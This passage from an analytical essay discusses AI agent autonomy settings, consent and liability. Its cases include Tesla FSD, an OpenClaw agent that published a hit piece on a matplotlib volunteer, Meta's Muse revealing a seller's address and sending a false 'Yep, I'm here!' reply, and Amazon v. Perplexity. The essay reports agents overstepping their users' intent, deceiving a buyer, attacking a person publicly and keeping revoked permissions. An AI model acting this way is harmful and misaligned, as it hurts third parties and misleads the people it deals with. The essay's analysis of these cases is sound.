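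Tesla owners pay their own speeding fines, which gives them some reason to choose a slower profile, but they can't set the speed itself. 凤凰网 also reports that the profiles change between software updates, so some owners find "Standard" too fast while others see "Mad Max" drive below the limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company doesn't plan to bring back the maximum-speed setting, which he considers bad design.

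European drivers seem to have kept direct control over speed settings. InsideEVs' *Tesla's FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe* relays accounts from people who rode in the cars and saw settings for a maximum speed and an offset from the speed limit, instead of the profiles American drivers have. Europe also approved the system differently. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested FSD for more than a year and a half before approving it, while American carmakers can essentially certify their own systems and regulators intervene if something goes wrong. As in the United States, the driver remains responsible.

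### Who should set a car's ethics?

A self-driving car might face a crash it can't avoid and have to put either its passengers or other people at greater risk. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed that passengers should decide in advance by setting a knob. One end would favour the passengers, the other would favour people outside the car, and the middle would count everyone's life equally. The manufacturer would only have to make sure that the car carries out the passengers' choice, and a programmer wouldn't impose one answer to a hard moral question on millions of people.

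Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, argued for a mandatory setting that minimises total harm. They think people would be safer if everyone had to ride in cars that could sacrifice their passengers, even those who say they would never ride in one. This is because personal settings would probably create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

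Suppose there are two groups of car owners, A and B. A car that minimises total harm raises its own group's risk by one death per million people a year. A car that protects its passengers avoids that increase but raises the other group's risk by three deaths per million. The table uses these invented numbers to show the added deaths per million in each group.

| | B's cars protect their passengers | B's cars minimise total harm |
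|---|---|---|
| **A's cars protect their passengers** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 4 |
| **A's cars minimise total harm** | A: 4, B: 0 | A: 1, B: 1 |

A's risk is lower by one if A's cars protect their passengers, whatever B chooses, and the same is true for B. If both choose this setting, each has a risk of three, but each would have a risk of one if neither did. A mandatory setting can secure the lower risk for both.

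The exact numbers don't matter much. A car that minimises total harm endangers its passengers only when doing so saves more people outside. Someone who is equally likely to be inside or outside a given car is therefore safer if every car follows this rule.

A defender of the knob could reply that owners should keep the choice but pay a fee for the self-protecting setting. Owners who mind the fee more than one extra death per million would then choose to minimise total harm without being forced to. But rich owners could still buy protection at other people's expense, which many people would find worse than having no choice.

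The argument for a mandatory setting often has to be different for AI agents. Drivers both create and face risks on the road, so a common rule can benefit each of them. But the seller's flatmates might not use an agent at all. A rule that protects them burdens the seller without giving anything in return, so it has to be justified by the flatmates' claim not to have the risk imposed on them. Thoma's argument for letting people set their own level of risk doesn't conflict with such a rule, since it covers only choices within a person's own sphere.

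### An agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice, though he had never agreed to deal with it. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent submitted a small speed improvement and, after Shambaugh closed the request, replied with a link to the post.

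In a series of posts under the same title, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions. He had also prepared this task for beginners, and spent longer describing and testing the improvement than it would have taken him to make it.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the software that Summer Yue had connected to her email. Each OpenClaw agent has a "soul" file that describes its personality, and both the operator and the agent can edit it. The default text includes "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". The second phrase works like a vague autonomy setting, since it is an instruction to ask less that doesn't specify what the agent may do instead.

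The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to a summary of their account on Longterm Wiki, they had scheduled the agent to run with minimal supervision. A blogger named Jonas reports that the operator denied ordering the attack and said they had only given the agent a "soul" and let it run. The operator had an obvious reason to deny it, so this is weak evidence about who started the attack. If the denial is true, the operator had in effect chosen "never ask" for publishing claims about a real person.

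The operator had almost nothing to lose from that choice. With *L*(user) close to zero, an approval prompt isn't worth even a few cents to a selfish operator, however carefully they would have read it. The harm fell on Shambaugh, who estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually when people had followed a link to its post rather than his. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

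Whether a person told the agent to attack Shambaugh matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. If nobody planned the attack, asking the operator for approval before publication might have stopped it, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it. Shambaugh himself thinks it makes little difference whether a person gave the instruction, because the agent was willing to attack him either way.

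Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless agents could create "responsibility gaps", in which no one can be held accountable for a harmful action. Responsibility is easier to assign in the matplotlib case, because somebody installed the agent, wrote its schedule and chose not to supervise it. A court could reasonably hold that person responsible, but Shambaugh didn't know who it was.

### When bold agents set the pace

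Bold users can also harm cautious ones by making caution too great a disadvantage. Suppose every buyer writes to five people selling the same keyboard and buys from whoever replies first. Sellers' agents with approval prompts turned off reply at once, while those that need approval reply a few hours later. If several replies arrive together, the buyer picks one at random. The table shows one seller's chance of making the sale.

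| Other sellers with prompts off | Chance with prompts on | Chance with prompts off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 13% | 82% |
| 50% | 1% | 39% |
| All | 0% | 20% |

When everyone has turned off their prompts, each seller has the same 20% chance as at the start, and nobody has gained any sales.

But all five sellers have taken on more risk. Suppose a sale earns $100, a prompt costs $0.50, and each unsupervised reply carries a 1% chance that the seller loses $500. If all five sellers are attentive and use prompts, each expects to make 0.20 × $100 − $0.50 = $19.50 per buyer. If all five turn the prompts off, each expects $20 − $5 = $15. If only one seller then goes back to using prompts, that seller makes no sales and loses $0.50 per buyer.

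Even the cautious seller, who counts the 1% risk as $9.95, has to follow the others and let their agent reply without approval, because doing so is still worth about $10 to them and waiting is worth less than $0. A provider that looked only at the settings would conclude that its users had a high risk tolerance, even though many of them would prefer a market where everyone's agent asked first.

This pressure is stronger when speed matters more. Buyers who compare offers overnight don't penalise a seller for sleeping. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying quickly by delivering all replies at the same time each evening, which would protect cautious sellers without changing anyone's agent.

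Similar pressure could arise at work. A developer who checks every command may look slow next to colleagues who use auto mode and submit more code changes for review. Reviewers then have more to check because of permission modes they didn't choose.

### Making users count other people's losses

Liability law can shift some of the loss back to the user. Suppose the flatmates recover their money from the seller in a fraction *d* of cases. The seller would then lose $500 + *d* × $4,500 on average when something goes wrong. A selfish seller would keep the prompt if *d* were above about 11%, so liability could change the seller's setting even if victims didn't win every time.

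They do need to know whom to sue, though, and the user has to be able to pay. Shambaugh couldn't identify the operator, and a seller with $600 in the bank can't repay $4,500. A provider is usually easier to find and has more money. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that reckless agents already expose their developers to legal and reputational harm. But a provider that had to pay for every user's mistakes would probably restrict careful users too.

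Liability would also give users a reason to want better protection than a prompt. The wrong attachment costs everyone together an average of $50 per action, and a prompt prevents only $2.50 of that if the seller is inattentive. An automated reviewer that stopped 89% of harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's test with clearly dangerous commands, would reduce the $50 to $5.50. A seller who had to pay the whole loss would turn on the reviewer whether or not they kept the prompts.

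Insurance can cover losses that users can't pay for themselves, and the insurer can price each setting before anything goes wrong. To cover the flatmates' losses, an insurer would have to charge about $45 per action without safeguards and about $5 with the reviewer, plus its own costs. At $45 per action, the seller would turn on the reviewer or sell the keyboard themselves.

Insurance works only if the insurer can see which setting the user has chosen. If everyone pays the same premium, insurance makes the problem worse, because users no longer fear a claim and don't save anything by being careful. Insurers would also have to estimate losses for products that change every few weeks. An anonymous operator wouldn't buy a policy voluntarily, so insurance would have to be a condition of running the agent, as it is for driving a car in most countries.

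Stricter rules for actions that reach outsiders don't require anyone to find the user afterwards. The agent could edit the user's own files freely but need approval to send a message, publish a post or change something that other people share. OpenAI's dots similarly ask before requesting a refund from a shop. Such rules are the best of these remedies for harm that money can't easily repair, such as damage to a person's reputation or the release of a home address.

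The user's approval isn't always enough, because a user who doesn't care about the victim has no reason to refuse. In Yan's simulated day, many people approved a public post about the user's travels, which mainly put the user at risk. People might approve risky actions more often when the risk falls on strangers.

Current automated reviewers don't fully solve this either. Claude Code's auto mode mainly checks whether the user authorised an action, which offers little protection to a third party whom the user is willing to harm. A reviewer for outgoing actions would have to check separately whether the person affected has a reasonable complaint. The model's training also helps, since a model can refuse a harmful request whatever the user's setting.

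The guardrail experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that such rules should name the forbidden act. "Never say that an item works unless the user has confirmed it" would probably restrain a seller's agent better than "be honest with buyers". Each kind of task needs its own rules, and nobody will think of them all. A provider could start with the acts that most often lead to complaints from people who aren't its users, if it gives those people a way to complain.

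### If most actions affect only the user

A defender of user choice might object that only a small share of what agents do puts other people at risk. Coding agents spend most of their time reading files, editing them and running tests. More than 90% of the actions in OpenAI's sample stayed inside the sandbox, and Anthropic found very few irreversible actions in its own sample. On this view, it would be strange to take away users' control over their own files because a few actions affect other people.

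The objection is right that most actions affect only the user, but the few that affect other people may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose that 98 actions in 100 affect only the user, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 loss. The other two affect outsiders, and each has a 1% chance of causing a $4,500 loss. The expected loss is $4.90 from the 98 private actions and $90 from the other two, so 2% of the actions account for about 95% of the expected harm.

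If outgoing actions are this rare, strict rules for them cost the user little. Two prompts per hundred actions cost $1, and the user's own risk tolerance can govern the other 98 actions. The objection therefore supports a narrow rule more than no rule.

Telling which actions are private is harder. An edit to a local file can look private but affect other people, either because someone else runs the program or because the file records the state of a running system, as some did in Ji and colleagues' tests. The seller's photo folder may contain a scan of a friend's passport. Software can recognise an outgoing email fairly reliably, but to recognise that a deletion or an edit will hurt someone, it has to know where the file came from and who else depends on it.

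Personal agents also differ from coding agents. When an agent sells a keyboard, the listing, the replies and the agreed price all reach strangers, and only the price research is private. A prompt before every outgoing action would bring back the dozen clicks the seller wanted to avoid, so the strict rules have to cover something narrower, such as what the agent claims about the keyboard's condition and which files it attaches.

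## What a user's consent can and cannot settle

A seller who turns off approval prompts has agreed to let the agent act without asking. If the sale goes badly, the provider can point to that choice. Whether this is a good answer depends on who is complaining and what the seller agreed to.

In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd observes that consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party. A host who invites a guest can't object to the guest being in the house. But if the guest parks across the neighbour's drive, the neighbour can still object, because the host had no power to give up the neighbour's complaint. Similarly, a user who chooses an autonomy setting gives up, at most, their own complaints about the risks they accepted.

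### What makes a choice count as consent

EU data protection law requires consent to be free, informed, specific and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. These conditions cover personal data, but they are also a good test of an autonomy setting.

Courts have long considered what people knew about a risk when deciding whether they accepted it. In 1929, New York's highest court rejected a claim by James Murphy, who had broken his kneecap on the Flopper, a Coney Island ride with a moving belt that threw people off their feet. He had watched others fall before he got on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo added that the case would have been different if the dangers had been hidden, or so serious that visitors would assume the park had taken precautions. AI agents are closer to Cardozo's exception, because new users can't watch other people's agents fail before using their own.

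Consent also has to be freely given. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form waiving a hospital patient's right to sue for negligence, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. Most people can sell a keyboard without an agent, so they choose more freely than the patient did. An employee whose manager expects them to use a particular permission mode has less choice.

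Specific scope is the hardest condition of consent for agents to meet. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that people consent to an action under a description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to everything the action involves. A patient may agree to "a blood test" without agreeing to everything the laboratory could learn from it. Similarly, a seller may agree to "automatic replies" without realising that a reply can contain their address.

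Withdrawing consent works only for the future. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that users can't take back what it has already seen. OpenAI lets people stop its dots from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but users have to make a separate request to delete what the agent received earlier. Some agents have also kept permissions that users tried to revoke.

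A user's click can satisfy a company's procedure even if the user didn't understand the risk or accept it freely. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp made a similar distinction for medicine in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In one sense, a patient consents by deliberately authorising a treatment that they understand, free from other people's control. In another, the patient consents by doing whatever the hospital's rules require, such as signing a form. Software can record only this second kind of consent, which a person can give without the first.

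The law professor Daniel Solove doubts that better forms would close the gap. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argues that people often don't read or understand privacy notices, and that even careful readers face too many companies to manage and can't foresee how separate pieces of data will combine. Agents make the last problem worse. For example, a seller might reasonably let an agent read their calendar, and separately let it give buyers their address. Together, the two permissions let it tell a stranger where the seller lives and that they are away until Sunday.

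Solove calls his problem a dilemma because the obvious remedy, overriding people's choices to protect them, takes away the freedom that consent is supposed to respect. His later article *Murky Consent* (2024) proposes a compromise in which the law would let companies rely on doubtful consent, but only for limited purposes and with duties that include not defeating people's reasonable expectations and not creating unreasonable risks. Under this approach, an "always allow" click would still let the agent work without constant questions, but the provider couldn't treat it as agreement to everything the software classified under that permission.

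### The keyboard Muse tried to sell

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's personal agent Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reports that within a day Muse had agreed a deal and given a buyer Robb's address, and the buyer had come to collect the keyboard while Robb was out. Muse had also sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. By Robb's account, Muse had accepted a "lowball price" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

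Muse later gave Robb a timeline in which the buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m., sent several messages, received the false reply at 9:27, and left at 9:38 after giving Robb a negative rating. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence, but the Guardian, which reviewed messages from the exchange, also reported a wait of about 20 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

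At first, Meta and Robb seemed to contradict each other. David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote that in similar cases Meta had consistently found that the agent followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had shown up. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that, at that stage, Muse might have either overstepped its permissions or acted on one it already had.

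A later EconoTimes account supports the second explanation. Robb had entered his building's address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. After reviewing the activity with Meta, he said he had learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". EconoTimes is a secondary source, but in its version both sides could be telling the truth.

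It also fits what Meta has said about Muse's design. A component called the Sentinel checks everything the agent does to the outside world and, according to SiliconANGLE, asks the user only if it can't find an existing policy that authorises the action. On Marketplace, the agent can answer a question, accept an offer or invite someone to a flat by sending a message. These are very different decisions, but a policy that covers messages would authorise all three, so the Sentinel would not ask the user about any of them.

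The table separates the permission from what Robb and the buyer understood.

| What Muse did | What the permission covered | What Robb says he expected | What the buyer agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered enquiries | Replies without a new prompt | The same | Exchanging messages with a seller |
| Accepted a low offer | Apparently covered, as a reply | Another question first | Buying at that price |
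| Gave out the address and arranged a visit | The template containing the address | A separate approval for any visit | Travelling to collect the keyboard |
| Wrote "Yep, I'm here!" | Apparently covered, as a reply | Nothing of the kind | Nothing that would justify a false answer |

Robb consented in that he completed Meta's procedure, but by his own account he hadn't knowingly authorised the visit. Meta's finding establishes that the software followed the recorded permission, but doesn't address his complaint that the permission was too broad. He contributed to the result by entering his address, though a seller can want an agent to know where the keyboard is without wanting it to invite buyers there.

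If Robb had read a perfect explanation and still clicked "Allow Always", he would have had little to complain about had Muse then accepted a low price or sent out his address. But the buyer would have stood outside for just as long. Nobody had asked the buyer to accept the risk of a false reply, and Robb couldn't have accepted it for them. The buyer's only immediate remedy was to give Robb a bad rating, which penalized him for the agent's mistake. Sataua reports that the two eventually made amends.

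The same limit applies to information about people who never use the agent. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse's memory may expose private details about users' friends, family and contacts. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises users that they control their own agent and choose how much it can access, but this promise does not extend to a friend whose messages are in the user's inbox.

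According to Robb, Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer, which would help sellers who read it. A more specific design would ask separately about answering questions, accepting an offer and revealing an address, so that a seller could get help with questions without having to accept the other two.

### A permission for someone else's website

A user may also try to permit something that isn't theirs to permit. For example, a customer's permission may not be enough to let an AI agent use a shop's website if the shop doesn't want agents there.

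The US courts have been considering this since Amazon sued Perplexity. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026). Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its servers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

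An earlier case supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected Facebook users' data with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, compared this to borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box and taking a shotgun to the bank. The bank can throw the visitor out despite the friend's permission. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while Amazon's case against it continued.

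On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the technical point on which the decision turned:

1. Comet, running on the customer's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions about where to go next, and the browser on the customer's computer carries them out.

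On the evidence the judges had, Perplexity's servers therefore never contacted Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. This had not been obvious to them at the June hearing, where Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters, according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia.

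The ruling settles less about users' power to authorise agents than the result suggests. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges ruled only on the meaning of "access" in hacking law. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's customers, who may be the ones breaking Amazon's rules if they are the ones accessing the site. The judges also worried about customers' liability, because Amazon's reading of the law could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

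On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to FindLaw (2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from the company's own servers contradicted.

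Amazon had started blocking Muse from its shop the evening before. Customers who sent the agent there saw a message that unauthorised AI agents violate the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use the login details without seeing them.

The August ruling may not protect Meta as well as it protected Perplexity. Comet runs on the customer's computer, whereas Muse uses a browser on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud, so a court could decide that Meta, not the customer, is entering Amazon's site. In both cases, customers can agree on their own behalf to let an agent use their account, but they can't waive Amazon's right to object.

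There are good reasons to limit what websites may demand of everyone, but they don't give an individual user the authority to ignore a demand that the law allows. Amazon, for example, earns money from what it shows people on its pages, so it has a commercial reason to keep out agents that ignore that content. Goldman warns that if every website could set its own legally binding conditions for access, people would risk breaking the law during ordinary browsing.

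### Who pays when an authorised agent errs

Suppose a user links a debit card to an agent and tells it to buy a keyboard for up to $200, but the agent spends $2,000. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, protects consumers from unauthorised transfers. A user who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and a user who doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of receiving the bank statement that shows them can lose more.

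An agent's mistake may not count as an unauthorised transfer. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the card to, until the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when that person exceeds the consumer's instructions, so someone who lends a relative a card for groceries must pay if the relative buys a television.

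The rules predate AI agents, and the word "person" fits software awkwardly. But the user isn't clearly better off whether the agent counts as a person or a tool. If the agent is like a relative who was given the card, the user pays because they handed it over. If it is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held for a different law, the bank can argue that the user made the purchase. A user may therefore lose $2,000 when their agent misunderstands them, even though they may lose only $50 when their card is stolen. It is harder to say who pays when an attacker manipulates the agent with planted instructions, because Regulation E treats a card obtained through fraud as stolen, but here the attacker never obtains the card.

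A signed spending mandate could improve the user's position. If it sets a limit of $200, the user can at least prove that a $2,000 purchase exceeded what they approved.

Contract law also tends to hold users to what their agents do. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets automated programs form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Ontario, where Robb lives, also recognises contracts made by electronic agents. If Muse uses Robb's account to accept an offer, the buyer can reasonably believe that Robb accepted it. The buyer can't see a private instruction such as "ask me first", so it matters only between Robb and Meta.

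The main exception is for mistakes the other side knows about. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two automated accounts had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on a trading platform. The platform reversed the trades, which the court ruled it had no right to do. Since programs can't know anything, the judges asked what the programmer of the winning side's software had known, and found that he hadn't been trying to exploit a mistake. A United Nations model law on automated contracts (2024) includes a similar rule. A party can't rely on an automated action if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

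So a $350 sale of the keyboard after some haggling would probably stand. If the agent sold a $500 keyboard for $5, the buyer might not be able to keep it, since almost anyone would suspect an error.

Consumers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. Since June 2026, businesses in the EU have also had to provide an online way to cancel. If the user cancels an agent's mistaken purchase in time, the mistake costs little more than the return postage. The right has exceptions, such as hotel bookings for particular dates, and it doesn't cover sales between private individuals, such as Robb's.

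Recent guidance in Europe generally assigns an agent's actions to whoever uses it. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, published model rules that generally attribute a digital assistant's actions to the consumer. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses in 2026 that they are responsible for how their AI agents treat customers, much as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This seems fair for a business, which can test the agent and negotiate with the supplier. A consumer can do neither, so the argument for holding them to their agent's mistakes is weaker. Even if a buyer has the right to rely on a deal the agent made, that doesn't have to settle whether the user or the provider ultimately pays for the mistake.

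### What the provider still owes

The user's choice of setting is only one cause of the harm, because the provider also chose what "Allow Always" covers and how the prompt describes it. A provider might argue that the user chose the risk by choosing the setting, but that argument leaves out the provider's own choices.

Clatterbuck and colleagues treat responsibility as shared between users and developers, who owe users a duty of care. US negligence law has a well-known test of how much care is enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm:

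*B* < *P* × *L*.

This resembles the rule for when an agent should ask, except that the provider can spread the cost of a precaution over all its users. Suppose a separate permission for sharing addresses costs $100,000 to build, and a million people use the agent to sell things. Without the permission, one in a thousand sellers has an unexpected visitor, which costs the seller and buyer $200 in total. The permission costs $0.10 per seller and prevents an average loss of $0.20, so the provider should build it. No seller could buy this protection alone, and it would cost the provider no more to build if all million had clicked "Allow Always".

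People can still blame the person who was supposed to be watching. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to supervise the car, had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television show.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also described many decisions by Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had switched off the car maker's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the number of supervisors in each car from two to one. It could have checked recordings of its supervisors for inattention, but rarely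 did.

A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The supervisor, Vasquez, was the only person to face criminal charges, and received three years of supervised probation after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. The decision not to prosecute Uber doesn't mean that the company had been careful, and it had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

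A human supervisor can take the blame for a system over which they have limited control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An approval prompt can put a user in the same position. If the user clicks "allow" on the fiftieth command of the afternoon, the log will show that a person approved it.

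Some differences between the cases count against Vasquez. Uber was paying Vasquez to watch the road, and the danger was obvious, while a user is an untrained customer who may not recognise the harmful command. But in both cases, the person's attention predictably fades because the system usually works. The user's inattention doesn't excuse a provider that knows this and adds no other safeguard. Herzberg, like the buyer outside Robb's building, had no part in the arrangement between the company and the supervisor.

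New EU rules on product liability also limit how far a company can shift responsibility to users by agreement. They apply to products, explicitly including software, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect causes injury, property damage or the loss of personal data, the person harmed can claim against the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can't exclude this in its terms. A court may reduce the award if that person was also at fault, so a user's careless setting could still matter. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, so they might help someone whose agent deleted the family photos but not someone whose agent sold a keyboard for too little.

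### When an informed choice does shift responsibility

A user's choice can sometimes justify leaving a loss with them. Suppose a developer reads that an agent damages a project about once in 500 sessions, declines a free sandbox and a backup, and turns on bypass mode because it saves an hour a day. The agent then destroys a week of the developer's own work. The developer knew the risk and benefited from the setting. If the provider had to compensate them, it would have to recover the money from all its customers, including those who had put up with the prompts to avoid this risk.

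The example works because the developer knew the likely harm and how often it happened, which is much more than a warning to "use at your own risk" would have told them, and they had a reasonable alternative. The setting worked as labeled, and the damage was of the kind described and fell on the developer, who had accepted it. The provider had also taken the precautions whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. The developer could fairly have complained if the agent had ignored a deny rule, because they had accepted that the agent would make mistakes but not that its controls would fail.

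Claude Code's bypass dialog, in which the user accepts responsibility, meets some of these conditions. It appears before the user starts, other modes are available, and Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments. These are good reasons to hold users responsible for ordinary damage to their own files. But a user who clicks through the dialog without knowing how often such damage happens has accepted less than the developer in the example, and the user's acceptance can't bind a customer whose data the agent leaks.

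A user's choice can shift only part of the responsibility for a loss. In the earlier example, the wrong attachment costs the seller $500 and the flatmates $4,500. Suppose a court finds the seller 40% responsible, for turning off prompts after a clear warning, and the provider 60% responsible, for leaving a known fault with attachments unrepaired. The seller could recover $300 of their own loss. The flatmates should receive the full $4,500, with $1,800 coming from the seller and $2,700 from the provider. If the warning had been vague, the court might put the seller's share at 10%, and the seller would recover $450 and contribute $450. The quality of the seller's consent affects how the seller and the provider split the losses, but not how much the flatmates are owed.
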